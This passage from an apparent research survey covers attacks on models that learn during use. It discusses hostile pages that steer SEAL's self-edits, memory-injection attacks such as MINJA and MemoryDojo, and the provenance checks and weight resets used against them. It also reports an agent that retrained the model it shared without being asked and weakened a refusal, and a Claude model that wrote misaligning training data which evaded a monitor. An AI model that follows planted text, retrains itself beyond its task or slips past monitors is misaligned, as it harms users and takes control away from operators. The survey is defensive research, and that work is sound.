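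All these methods try to make the winning answer correct, but a tied prompt can already have a correct winning answer, so even a perfect check of the mathematics would reward the harmful text along with it. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that accurate rewards do not guarantee safety. In models trained with verified answers, 200 poisoned prompts were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the dataset. That attack targets training before release. As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have attacked majority-vote rewards at test time or tested any of the newer stabilizing methods against tied prompts.

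## Documents that steer the training data a model writes for itself

Some methods train a model on self-edits, the training text it writes after reading a document. The document can give an outsider more influence than majority voting does, where an attacker can choose the questions but the model supplies the answers it trains on. The main example is SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. It is unrelated to *SEAL* (2026), a tool-poisoning attack on agents, and to a defence for fine-tuning services also called SEAL.

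### The inner and outer loops

The inner loop makes a single update. The model receives a passage C with a request to list its implications, and the list it writes is the self-edit SE. Software then trains a LoRA adapter on the list with the usual next-token loss:

SE ∼ p(· | C; θ)

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without having it in the context.

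The outer loop runs before deployment and teaches the model to write more useful self-edits. In each round, Zweiger and colleagues took 50 passages from SQuAD, a public set of Wikipedia passages with questions and answers. The model wrote five self-edits for each passage. They trained three fresh copies of the model on each self-edit, using different random seeds, and used the copies' average accuracy as the reward. They then fine-tuned the model to write the best of the five, having found two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms unstable. They ran two rounds, each taking 750 small training runs and about six hours on two data-centre GPUs.

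### Results and forgetting

Qwen2.5-7B was asked 974 questions about 200 new passages, and the table shows how many it answered correctly. The model trained on one passage at a time for the first column and on all 200 together for the second.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
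| With implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage itself taught the model almost nothing it could recall, but training on restatements of it helped a great deal. The wording of the request for those restatements mattered as much as the outer loop. Without the outer loop, asking for a long list of implications gave 49.3%, and asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%. Two rounds of the outer loop raised the rewriting result to 55.6%.

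In a second experiment, the self-edit contained training settings instead of text. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to solve grid puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which a few examples show a rule. Its self-edits specified which kinds of altered copies of the examples to train on, such as rotated or resized grids, as well as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which tokens counted towards the loss. After an outer loop on 11 puzzles, 29 of its 40 self-edits for eight new puzzles (72.5%) led to a correct answer. The success rate was 20% before the outer loop, and zero when the model had the examples in its context but did not train on them. Settings chosen by people solved every puzzle, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that good settings could solve.

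One model received eight passages in a row. After each, it was updated and retested on the earlier ones. Its accuracy on those gradually declined but never collapsed completely. The outer loop had not rewarded the model for keeping old knowledge.

### A hostile page in the loop

Suppose an attacker's page about dishwashers falsely reports that a manufacturer has recalled one of its machines. SEAL pastes the page into the prompt that asks the model for implications, so the model reads the attacker's words alongside the operator's. It might write ten implications, four of which repeat the false claim or build on it. The software splits the list at the line breaks and treats each line as a separate training document. With the settings that worked best in the single-passage experiment, it makes ten passes through the list and takes one gradient step per line, so 40 of the 100 steps would train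 the model on the false recall.

In the notation of the general form, the update is now

θ′ = T(θ, SE(C); λ)

The attacker controls only C and has to anticipate what the model will write about it. With a copy of an open model, an attacker could test different pages and read the self-edits they produce. Text from an agent's stored notes could enter the loop the same way.

The paper's descriptions differ on whether the model trains on the passage as well as the self-edit. If it does, the attacker's exact words also affect the weights.

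As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have attacked a self-editing model. Zweiger and colleagues ran SEAL on ordinary passages and did not measure refusals. Their knowledge experiment used a base model, which has only learned to predict text and has no safety training to lose. The risks below are inferences from how SEAL works and from experiments on related methods.

### False claims in many forms

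Saka found that plain next-token updates did not help models recall a document's details, which gave some reassurance that models would not learn planted facts this way. Self-edits weaken that reassurance because they restate a claim in several different wordings, and training on this kind of text raised recall from 33.5% to 47.0%.

Splitting the list can also separate a claim from its context. If the claim that the machine is under recall is on one line and the manufacturer's denial is on another, the model trains on the two separately. An implication may also leave out that the claim came from a single web page.

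The outer loop doesn't discourage this. SQuAD's correct answers come from the passages, so the reward measures how well the model absorbs a passage, whether or not the passage is true. Training a model to absorb accurate passages would probably also make it better at absorbing false ones.

Still, a model might often fail to learn a single planted detail. SEAL's gain of 14.3 points equals about a fifth of the questions the model originally got wrong, and the best rewriting prompt's gain equals about a third. An attacker could improve the odds by building the whole page around one claim. But a claim that contradicts what the model already knows may be harder to plant than a new fact, and the SQuAD experiment didn't test this.

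Clean documents in the same training run would offer only limited protection. When the model trained on 200 passages together, each passage supplied about 0.5% of the self-edits, and accuracy still rose by 11 points. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data.

### Instructions followed while writing the self-edit

A page can also contain instructions to the model. An ordinary prompt injection changes what the model writes in the current context. In SEAL, what the model writes becomes training data, so an injection that succeeds once can also change later answers.

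Someone who writes a web page could gain some control over the assistant's side of a training example by steering the model's self-edits. The strongest attacks of Antonelli and colleagues depended on control over that side. A self-editing model might write the compliant replies itself, especially if the operator asks for self-edits as questions and answers, one of the five formats Zweiger and colleagues tried.

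Those attacks needed only a few gradient steps, and a short self-edit in SEAL can lead to a hundred steps. But their training data already contained the compliant replies. In this case, the model would have to follow the page's instruction and write the examples itself. A model with good safety training might refuse. If the software then trained the model on that refusal, the model could become more likely to refuse in future.

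### Training settings chosen by the model

The operator fixed the learning rate and the number of passes in the knowledge experiment, but the model chose both in the puzzle experiment, so part of λ also depended on what the model had read. Success rose from 20% to 72.5% because the model got better at choosing these two settings, the altered copies and the tokens that counted towards the loss. The experiment does not separate the effects of these choices.

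An attacker who could raise the learning rate might ruin the model's answers or strengthen the effect of poisoned text, as larger steps seemed to do in the prompt-only attacks. This is the least pressing risk for now, because the input in the puzzle experiment was a few number grids, which leave little room for instructions. It would matter more in a system that both reads web pages and chooses its own settings.

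It is also the easiest to limit. To save computing time, Zweiger and colleagues discarded any self-edit in the outer loop that needed more than 375 training steps. A provider could enforce a similar limit during use and also cap the learning rate.

SEAL's outer loop needs passages that come with questions and answers, which most text lacks. The SEAL paper suggests having the model write its own questions while the passage is still in the context. A hostile passage could then influence both the training text and the test of whether the update worked. If the passage got the model to ask about the false recall, an update that taught the model about the recall would earn a high reward.

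### When rewriting weakens an attack

Rewriting can also protect the model. A list of implications leaves out much of the original, perhaps including the part the attacker cares about. Attacks that depend on exact wording, such as text optimized for a particular gradient, may fail once the text is paraphrased. The operator could also have a different model write the self-edits, which Zweiger and colleagues mention but don't test for security. Implications written by GPT-4.1 worked almost as well as SEAL's own on single passages, so the operator could choose a model that is good at ignoring injected instructions.

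However, mixing poisoned text with clean text can strengthen the poison's effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on examples of cheating on programming tests, each with an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 16%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate did not change.

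Their explanation is that the task and the unusual instruction always appear together in the poisoned data, so a model trained only on that data doesn't learn to connect the cheating with the instruction. The clean examples contain the same kind of task without the instruction or the cheating, so adding them teaches the model to connect the two. The effect therefore requires a feature that the poisoned examples have and the clean ones lack. Whether such a feature would survive in a self-edit is unknown, but an operator can't assume that a few bad lines among many harmless ones will have no effect.

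### Checking the document or the self-edit

A filter on incoming documents examines C, but the model trains on SE, the self-edit it writes. A page with no harmful content could still include a request that leads the model to write some. The filter could also block a page for a passage that the self-edit would have left out. To check what will change the weights, a provider has to screen the self-edit. This is possible because the self-edit is plain text that exists before the update begins, but future systems may not all produce such text. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies models that edit their own weights and repair damaged copies of themselves. If a model changes weights without writing any training text, the provider has no text to screen.

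Screening the self-edit would not catch everything either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told one of Anthropic's Claude models to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to check training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

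The experiment was deliberately set up to favour the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. Someone writing a hostile document would be in a much weaker position, with no direct control over the self-edit and probably no way of knowing whether it had passed the monitor. The experiment is still relevant to self-editing systems, where a language model writes all the training data, because it shows that a language model can write harmful training data that a monitor classifies as harmless.

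### An agent that retrained its own model

Some agents have turned to retraining without being asked. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the security company Irregular released in September 2026, describes a system that used one open model for two jobs. One copy ran an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language called kelp, and another ran a coding agent that maintained the application.

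The application initially scored 0% on a set of test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version. It identified the model it shared with the application as the cause and replaced it with a fine-tuned version, which changed both the application and all future copies of the agent.

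Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and weights available, and less often when the application's code offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested training, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

Irregular also demonstrated two side effects of retraining. A model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source, and in another case a model lost a learned refusal. Both changes affected every service that used the shared model.

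This is indirect evidence about self-edits, because the agent was doing a routine repair and no hostile document steered it. But it shows that a model can choose its own training data, weaken a refusal and put the result into use within one system. An attacker would need a way to influence the data the agent chooses. Users of the application could have one, because a maintenance agent might reasonably train on the user requests that the application got wrong.

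## Injected text in the stored memory of agents

Many agents keep written notes between sessions while their model's weights stay fixed. The notes may record a user's preferences, facts from documents, or how the agent solved past tasks. Memory injection is getting an agent to store attacker-written text that it will read in later tasks. Researchers have studied this far more than lasting weight changes, so it provides the closest evidence on what happens when untrusted text remains after the session it came from.

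### The four stages of an attack

An agent reads untrusted content, such as an email, and stores something from it. A later task retrieves the stored text and puts it in the context, where it changes the agent's behavior. For example, an email might falsely state that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might forward one invoice, while an agent that stores the claim as a preference might forward every later one.

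Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process in two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The writer W adds notes about the input U to the memory M. In a later session with input U′, the retriever R selects notes, and the model G uses them to produce the answer y. The attacker's text appears only in U.

An attack's success rate means little unless readers know whether it measures storage, retrieval or action. If an agent stores 90% of planted texts, retrieves half of those and acts on 40% of what it retrieves, 18% of the attacks succeed. Even careful papers mix these stages up. *Hidden in Memory* gives the range 60–89% once as a retrieval rate and once as the rate at which agents acted on memories they had retrieved. Its results support the second reading.

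### Early demonstrations and a replication

In 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could write to it. His Embrace The Red blog post *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes false memories planted through a Google document, an uploaded image and, less reliably, a web page. ChatGPT displayed a notice when its memory changed, and users could inspect and delete the entries. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. According to his later post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger then used a planted memory to leak data from later chats, and OpenAI fixed that leak in September 2024. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) describes a similar demonstration on Gemini.

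Unlike these demonstrations, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often its attack, MINJA, works. The tested agents keep one memory for all users and retrieve past queries and solutions from it as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user whose queries lead the agent to write and store faulty reasoning, such as that one patient's data should be looked up under another patient's number. On average, the agents produced the faulty reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries and repeated it for 76.8% of later test queries.

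The conditions favored the attacker, because the memory started with at most four records and the attacker sent 10 or 15 queries per target. On one medical dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as other users' harmless queries increased from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on two other datasets.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) tried a smaller version in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, with two attack queries, one pair of patients and 50 wordings. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With six legitimate records stored, the rates were 6.7% and zero.

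Two of those six records concerned the targeted patient, which may matter more than the total number of records. The harmless queries in the original study never mentioned the target, so they competed less with the poisoned records for retrieval. Correct examples also seem to help once retrieved. When the agent retrieved ten records, enough to include all six legitimate ones and four poisoned, GPT-4o-mini made the error only 38% of the time.

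Sunil and colleagues infer that a real hospital system, with far more records, would be very hard to attack, but one pair of patients is weak evidence for that. Their "injection success rate" also fell from 100% to 27% on GPT-4o-mini, but they attribute the fall to the agent not retrieving the poisoned records. Dong and colleagues use the same term for the rate at which the agent writes poisoned records.

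### False memories about the user

In a study published in May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues gave the attacker less access than MINJA does. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares, and cannot see the memory or the later conversation. They used a language model to search for a reusable text that would make assistants save a false memory about the user, and tested this text on 700 combinations of documents and attacker goals. Some goals concerned conversation, such as a false preference for a brand, and others concerned an agent's actions.

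In the table, each assistant decides what to save. The last two columns cover later tasks related to the planted memory. For those tasks, the researchers placed the memory in the store themselves so that they could also test models that rarely saved one.

| Model | Stored, conversation goals | Stored, action goals | Retrieved, action goals | Acted on once retrieved, action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
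| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved memories meant to influence its actions, but it acted on most of those already in its store. A model that rarely saves such memories may therefore still act on them once they are stored.

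Across all the stages, the attack succeeded for 41% to 74% of related requests with conversation goals and 3% to 66% with action goals, depending on the model. It succeeded for at most 5% of unrelated requests.

The software around a model also affects how often it stores false memories. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. On the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, the attack planted its memory in 24 of 25 tries on each site. Those tries reused attacks that had worked in the main experiment and measured only whether the memory was stored.

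Instructions not to save memories from outside content gave uneven protection. An optimized set of instructions cut storage of conversation goals to 6.2% or less on every model, but an adaptive attack raised it to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6.

### Attacks spread over several records

A planted memory can look harmless when the agent stores it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single record is openly harmful. At the second, several plausible records cause harm only in combination. At the third, one record stays inactive until a particular occasion, such as a month-end report. The table gives the share of final answers that matched the attacker's target, averaged over ten models that include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

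| Defence | One harmful record | Several that combine | One that waits | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Combination of defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The combination lowered accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. Favouring reliable sources helped mainly against attacks that need several records to work together, probably because dropping one record breaks the attack.

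Gao and colleagues argue that checks before storage inherently miss some attacks because they examine each record before its harm appears. The direction of their results supports this, but the consistency check still more than halved attack success at both harder levels. Retrieval was the attacker's main obstacle at the second level. With checks before storage in place, 38.6% of attacks at that level failed because the agent did not retrieve every necessary record. When the agent retrieved them all, 83.6% succeeded.

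### One poisoned result over many tasks

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) follows a single planted text through long series of tasks. The benchmark has 155 series and connects agents to five memory systems. The attacker adds text to one tool result in the first task and does nothing more. In the table, the agent is GPT-5.6 Luna, all tasks come from one area of work, and another model optimized the planted text for each memory system.

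| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Attack carried out in later tasks | Series with at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the injected text every time but rarely returned it, because its search returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the planted instruction. Judged by storage rate alone, Graphiti would look like the most vulnerable of the five.

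The poison also spread to new notes, because when an agent carried out the attack, the memory system could write a note about what the agent had done. Depending on the system, in 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved poison, at least some of it came from notes written or altered after the original entry.

The effect weakened when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from four areas. The attack then occurred in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Memora still carried it out at least once in 45% of the series, while Letta never did. Without the added conversations, Letta still retrieved the poison more than half the time after 30 tasks. Yang and colleagues did not test defences.

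### Defences that track where a memory came from

Agents usually retrieve the memories most similar to the current request. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking doesn't take into account whether a memory is trustworthy. One remedy is to record where each memory came from and trust outside content less.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, use provenance to decide what a small agent on a phone or robot should keep. Their system, CURATOR, scores each entry m as

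ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m)

V is the entry's estimated usefulness, H its estimated harm, b its size in bytes, and λ the weight given to harm. Part of H is a suspicion score, which depends on the entry's origin, how often the agent has reinforced it, and how much it resembles an instruction. The scoring cut the attack success rate from 75% to zero. Without the suspicion score, the rate returned to 75%, because a poisoned entry can look useful. When the attacker forged the entry's origin, the rate reached 30%.

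Wu and colleagues describe the zero result as structural, but it depends on every poisoned entry in the test falling below the trust threshold. A false fact that doesn't resemble an instruction might not fall below it.

Trust scores that a language model assigns are less dependable. Sunil and colleagues tested a defence based on such scores with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate memories, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with perfect scores, 54 of which were poisoned.

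*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) provides a clearer test of provenance. Motwani ran six current models as office assistants over 60 simulated sessions. In one condition, the model saw a label on each memory from an outside document. In another, the software also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not start a payment or send data without the user's approval. The table shows how often a planted memory later caused a wrong action.

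| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. Enforcement also affects legitimate requests, since real suppliers do send new bank details by email. With no attacker present, the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user fell by 3 to 14 points, to 86% for every model. The planted texts were simple and never adapted to the defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

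Labels can also go missing or spread too far. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) cites Louck's argument that an attacker can hide the untrusted origin of text by having the agent summarize it. Motwani also found that when the software merged trusted and untrusted notes, the user's own statements inherited the untrusted label and later expired.

### Text memory and weights compared

Most of these defences rely on the memory being a set of separate texts. Fast weights lack that structure.

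| Question | Text memory | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator read it? | Yes | No, only test how the model behaves |
| Can the operator delete one item? | Yes, though later notes may repeat it | Not cleanly, but a reset removes everything |
| Can the operator trace its source? | Yes, if labels survive merging and summaries | Only roughly, from logs and influence estimates |
| Can the operator limit when it acts? | Yes, through retrieval and rules about actions | Mostly by switching the whole adapter off |
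| Can the operator copy it to others? | One note at a time, to agents built on any model | As a whole adapter, to copies of the same base model |

Being able to read an agent's stored memory helps less when each record looks harmless alone. A clearer advantage over adapter weights is that records can be deleted. When Gao and colleagues removed the poisoned records from what the agent had retrieved, 89% to 96% of corrupted answers became clean. Subtracting a bad gradient step from an adapter doesn't remove all of its influence, because later steps started from weights that the bad step had already changed.

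Copying notes or adapters between agents carries risks. When the agents in Wu and colleagues' hardware test shared all their notes, poison from one agent succeeded against another 66% of the time. Scoring the notes reduced this to 2–3%. Such scoring lets a provider withhold a single suspicious note, but a provider that shares an adapter must share everything the adapter has learned.

Two findings probably carry over to test-time training: systems save untrusted content, and its effects can appear long after the source has gone. The first applies even more strongly to weights. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to save 94% of Motwani's planted items, but a model that trains on its whole context cannot leave any of it out. Feng and colleagues' chat experiment already gives some direct evidence for the second, since the trained adapter made harmful answers more common even with the conversation removed.

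The success rates for attacks on stored memory do not carry over to models that train at test time, because a weight change needs no retrieval. A stored record has no effect if the memory search misses it. A changed adapter is used on every input, though its effect may be too weak to alter the answer. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the adapters mostly affected the request the attacker had prepared for, much as a planted memory affects requests on its topic, but without a search.

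Legitimate notes in a well-filled memory can protect an agent by competing with poisoned ones for limited space in the context. This protection may not extend to weights, because harmless training text doesn't compete in that way and may do little to undo the damage. Poison split across several texts might also face one fewer obstacle, since all the updates are already in the same weights when the request arrives. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility by giving the same planted texts to a memory system and to a model that trains on them. Some agents may use both memory and test-time training, and a service that trains on stored notes could write a poisoned one back into the weights after a reset.

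## How long an injected weight change lasts

An injected weight change lasts until the operator restores earlier weights or later training overwrites it, so its duration depends mostly on which weights the service keeps. By comparison, a note planted in an agent's memory stays until someone deletes it.

| What the service keeps | Who is at risk | What ends the effect | Evidence on language models |
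|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after each answer | The reader of that answer | The reset | Direct, but only from attackers who also make the request |
| Fast weights for one sequence | Anyone who relies on the rest of the sequence | The end of the sequence | No attacks tested |
| An adapter for one session | The user in that session | Deleting the adapter and the conversation | Direct, but only from attackers in their own sessions |
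| An adapter for one user or team | That user or team, in every later session | Deleting the adapter or restoring an older copy | No attacks tested |
| One set of weights for everyone | Every user | Restoring older weights for everyone | Harmful prompts mixed into majority-vote training |

An attacker who poisons an adapter that only they use gets harmful answers but doesn't directly harm other users. Other users are at risk if they share the weights or if a document carries the attacker's text into their own adapter. If a user's adapter is kept between chats, a page pasted into a chat in March could still affect answers in June.

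### What resets cost and what they prevent

Frequent resets shorten an attack's effect but also discard useful learning. Computer vision researchers have measured this trade-off on very long image streams, without an attacker.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which the kind of damage changes gradually while the difficulty stays constant. All but one of the leading adaptation methods eventually did worse than the same classifier without adaptation. Their own method, RDumb, trains with the same loss as ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or about 64,000 images. The table shows accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

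| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium streams, resets raised accuracy from 1.1% for ETA to 38.9% for RDumb. Recomputing the batch statistics without gradient steps never caused a collapse, so the damage came from accumulated weight changes. Short tests can miss this damage, since ETA averaged 43.8% and looked stable on a stream a tenth as long. EATA, the exception in the table, also fell below the unadapted model when Press and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer.

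RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, according to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). The best interval between resets also varies. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), resetting ten times as often cut average accuracy from 35.1% to 7.7%, while waiting two or five times as long changed it by less than a point. Resetting when the model showed signs of approaching collapse raised average accuracy to 38.3%. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, gained two to three points over RDumb with a similar method that detects shifts in the model's predictions.

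Resetting on a fixed schedule removes an injected change even if no one has noticed it, a security advantage that these accuracy figures don't reflect. A reset triggered by signs of collapse could leave a subtle change in place, such as one that affects only a single topic.

### Partial restoration and adjustable updates

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which combines weight averaging with restoring a small random part of the weights to their original values. According to Press and colleagues, CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights at each step. At that rate, a given weight has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of going 1,000 steps without being restored, and a less than 1% chance of going 5,000.

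CoTTA collapsed on the long streams even though it gradually restores its weights, much like a slow full reset. This is probably because each restored weight immediately starts training again on pseudo-labels from a network that is still almost entirely altered. An injected behaviour might return in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this.

PeTTA adjusts the size of its updates instead. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, measure how far the average features of each class have moved from their original positions and turn the distance into a number γ between 0 and 1. They then set

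λₜ = γₜλ₀ and αₜ = (1 − γₜ)α₀

where λ is the strength of the pull towards the original weights and α is the share of each update that enters the model. As the model drifts, the pull grows and the updates shrink. A further loss term penalises predictions that differ from the original model's.

Hoang and colleagues ran classifiers through the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images 20 times, with a few classes dominating each batch. RoTTA, an earlier method designed for such batches, had an error of 24.6% on the first pass and 70.3% on the last, compared with 43.5% without adaptation. RDumb's error stayed near 32%, while PeTTA's went from 24.3% to 23.0%, so PeTTA kept useful learning that RDumb's resets erased. TRIBE had even lower error on these images, but on ImageNet-C its error rose from 63.6% to 99.9%.

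Hoang and colleagues say that PeTTA can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating. PeTTA addresses accidental drift, and their own later attack, which resubmits misclassified images, raised its error considerably.

### Language models updated in sequence

Small language models can drift just as quickly. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained one LoRA adapter on three tasks in turn, which were central-bank statement classification, school science and arithmetic. Each task had 500 labelled examples, or about 31 gradient steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over all three tasks and the KL divergence of the model's next-token predictions from the original model's, measured on a fixed set of other prompts.

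| Model | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic | Drift after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% | 3.0, 3.7, 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 0.5, 0.4, 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% | 0.5, 0.7, 3.8 |

Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic, probably because the training answers were numbers without any working. An operator who checked only that the training loss had fallen could have missed this.

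Drift was a useful but inconsistent warning sign. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.85 with the tasks in this order but only −0.29 in the reverse order. Paula and colleagues conclude that drift can't yet be used to set a threshold for intervention. They did not measure refusals.

Cumulative updates can also make a model more resistant to attack. Fallah and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios in which another model tried to make it break the rules in its instructions. Their best algorithm raised the share of attempts it resisted from 27.2% to 75.2%, while the share was 24.1% with past examples in the context. Performance on earlier scenarios later fell by 4.2 points with the algorithm and 8.9 points with examples in context.

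The updates helped because a separate checker rewarded the model for following the rules. Next-token training on the same hostile messages would not include that reward.

### What providers had deployed by December 2026

The leading chat models do not appear to train on each conversation as it happens. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that companies freeze the weights of frontier models at deployment and that chat memory is a separate database. No major provider appears to have announced a change by early December.

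Some companies retrain models on user interactions within hours. The most open account comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its tests and releases the result. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

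In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer's training isn't strictly test-time training, because a current conversation doesn't change the weights used to answer it. But its updates accumulate in shared weights, and untrusted input can reach those updates.

Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* describes how Baseten hosts models for Trajectory, a startup that retrains them on records of their use. The pipeline merges a newly trained LoRA adapter into the base model, checks the result and puts it into service in about an hour. Each customer can have its own model.

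Other startups have similar aims. *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, presents Engram, which trains a team's knowledge into a model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 companies built around some form of learning during use. According to the newsletter, stored memories and revised instructions are arriving first because they are easy to inspect and reverse. Routine weight updates are harder to adopt, partly because of concerns about poisoning, auditing and rollback.

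Separate adapters take much less memory to serve than separate models. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would take 16 terabytes. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million weights and takes 84 megabytes, so one base model and 1,000 such adapters take about 100 gigabytes. Requests from different users can also share the base model's computation. According to *Per-User Multi-LoRA* (2026), a set of research notes, current software can serve thousands of adapters on one graphics processor.

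Baseten still merges each adapter before deployment so it can check the result for each model architecture. Its next goal is to choose an adapter for each request.

### Three ways to survive a reset

A reset restores the weights, but the attacker's text or its effects may remain elsewhere in the system.

| Route | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The text stays in the history or memory, and the service trains on it again | A poisoned history affects answers from the original weights; planted notes return in later tasks | Training on the text again recreates the weight change |
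| The service saves the adapter or merges it into the base model | A service merges customers' adapters routinely | An injected change passes the checks and persists |
| Logs of the session enter later training | Cursor trains shared weights on user interactions | An attacker plants a chosen behaviour this way |

The first route requires no further action from the attacker. If a service deletes an adapter when a chat ends and trains on the saved conversation when the user reopens it, the same text will produce roughly the same update. A replay buffer, which stores past conversations for repeated training, can also expose the model to the attacker's text again. In Fallah and colleagues' system, a conversation can stay in the buffer for 25 or 50 updates. Restoring an old adapter without emptying the buffer would leave the attacker's text available for more training.

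Merging preserves the change because the new matrix, W + BA, gives the same outputs as the base matrix with the adapter attached, apart from rounding. Every later reset then returns to weights that include the injection. No one has tested whether the checks before release would catch it.

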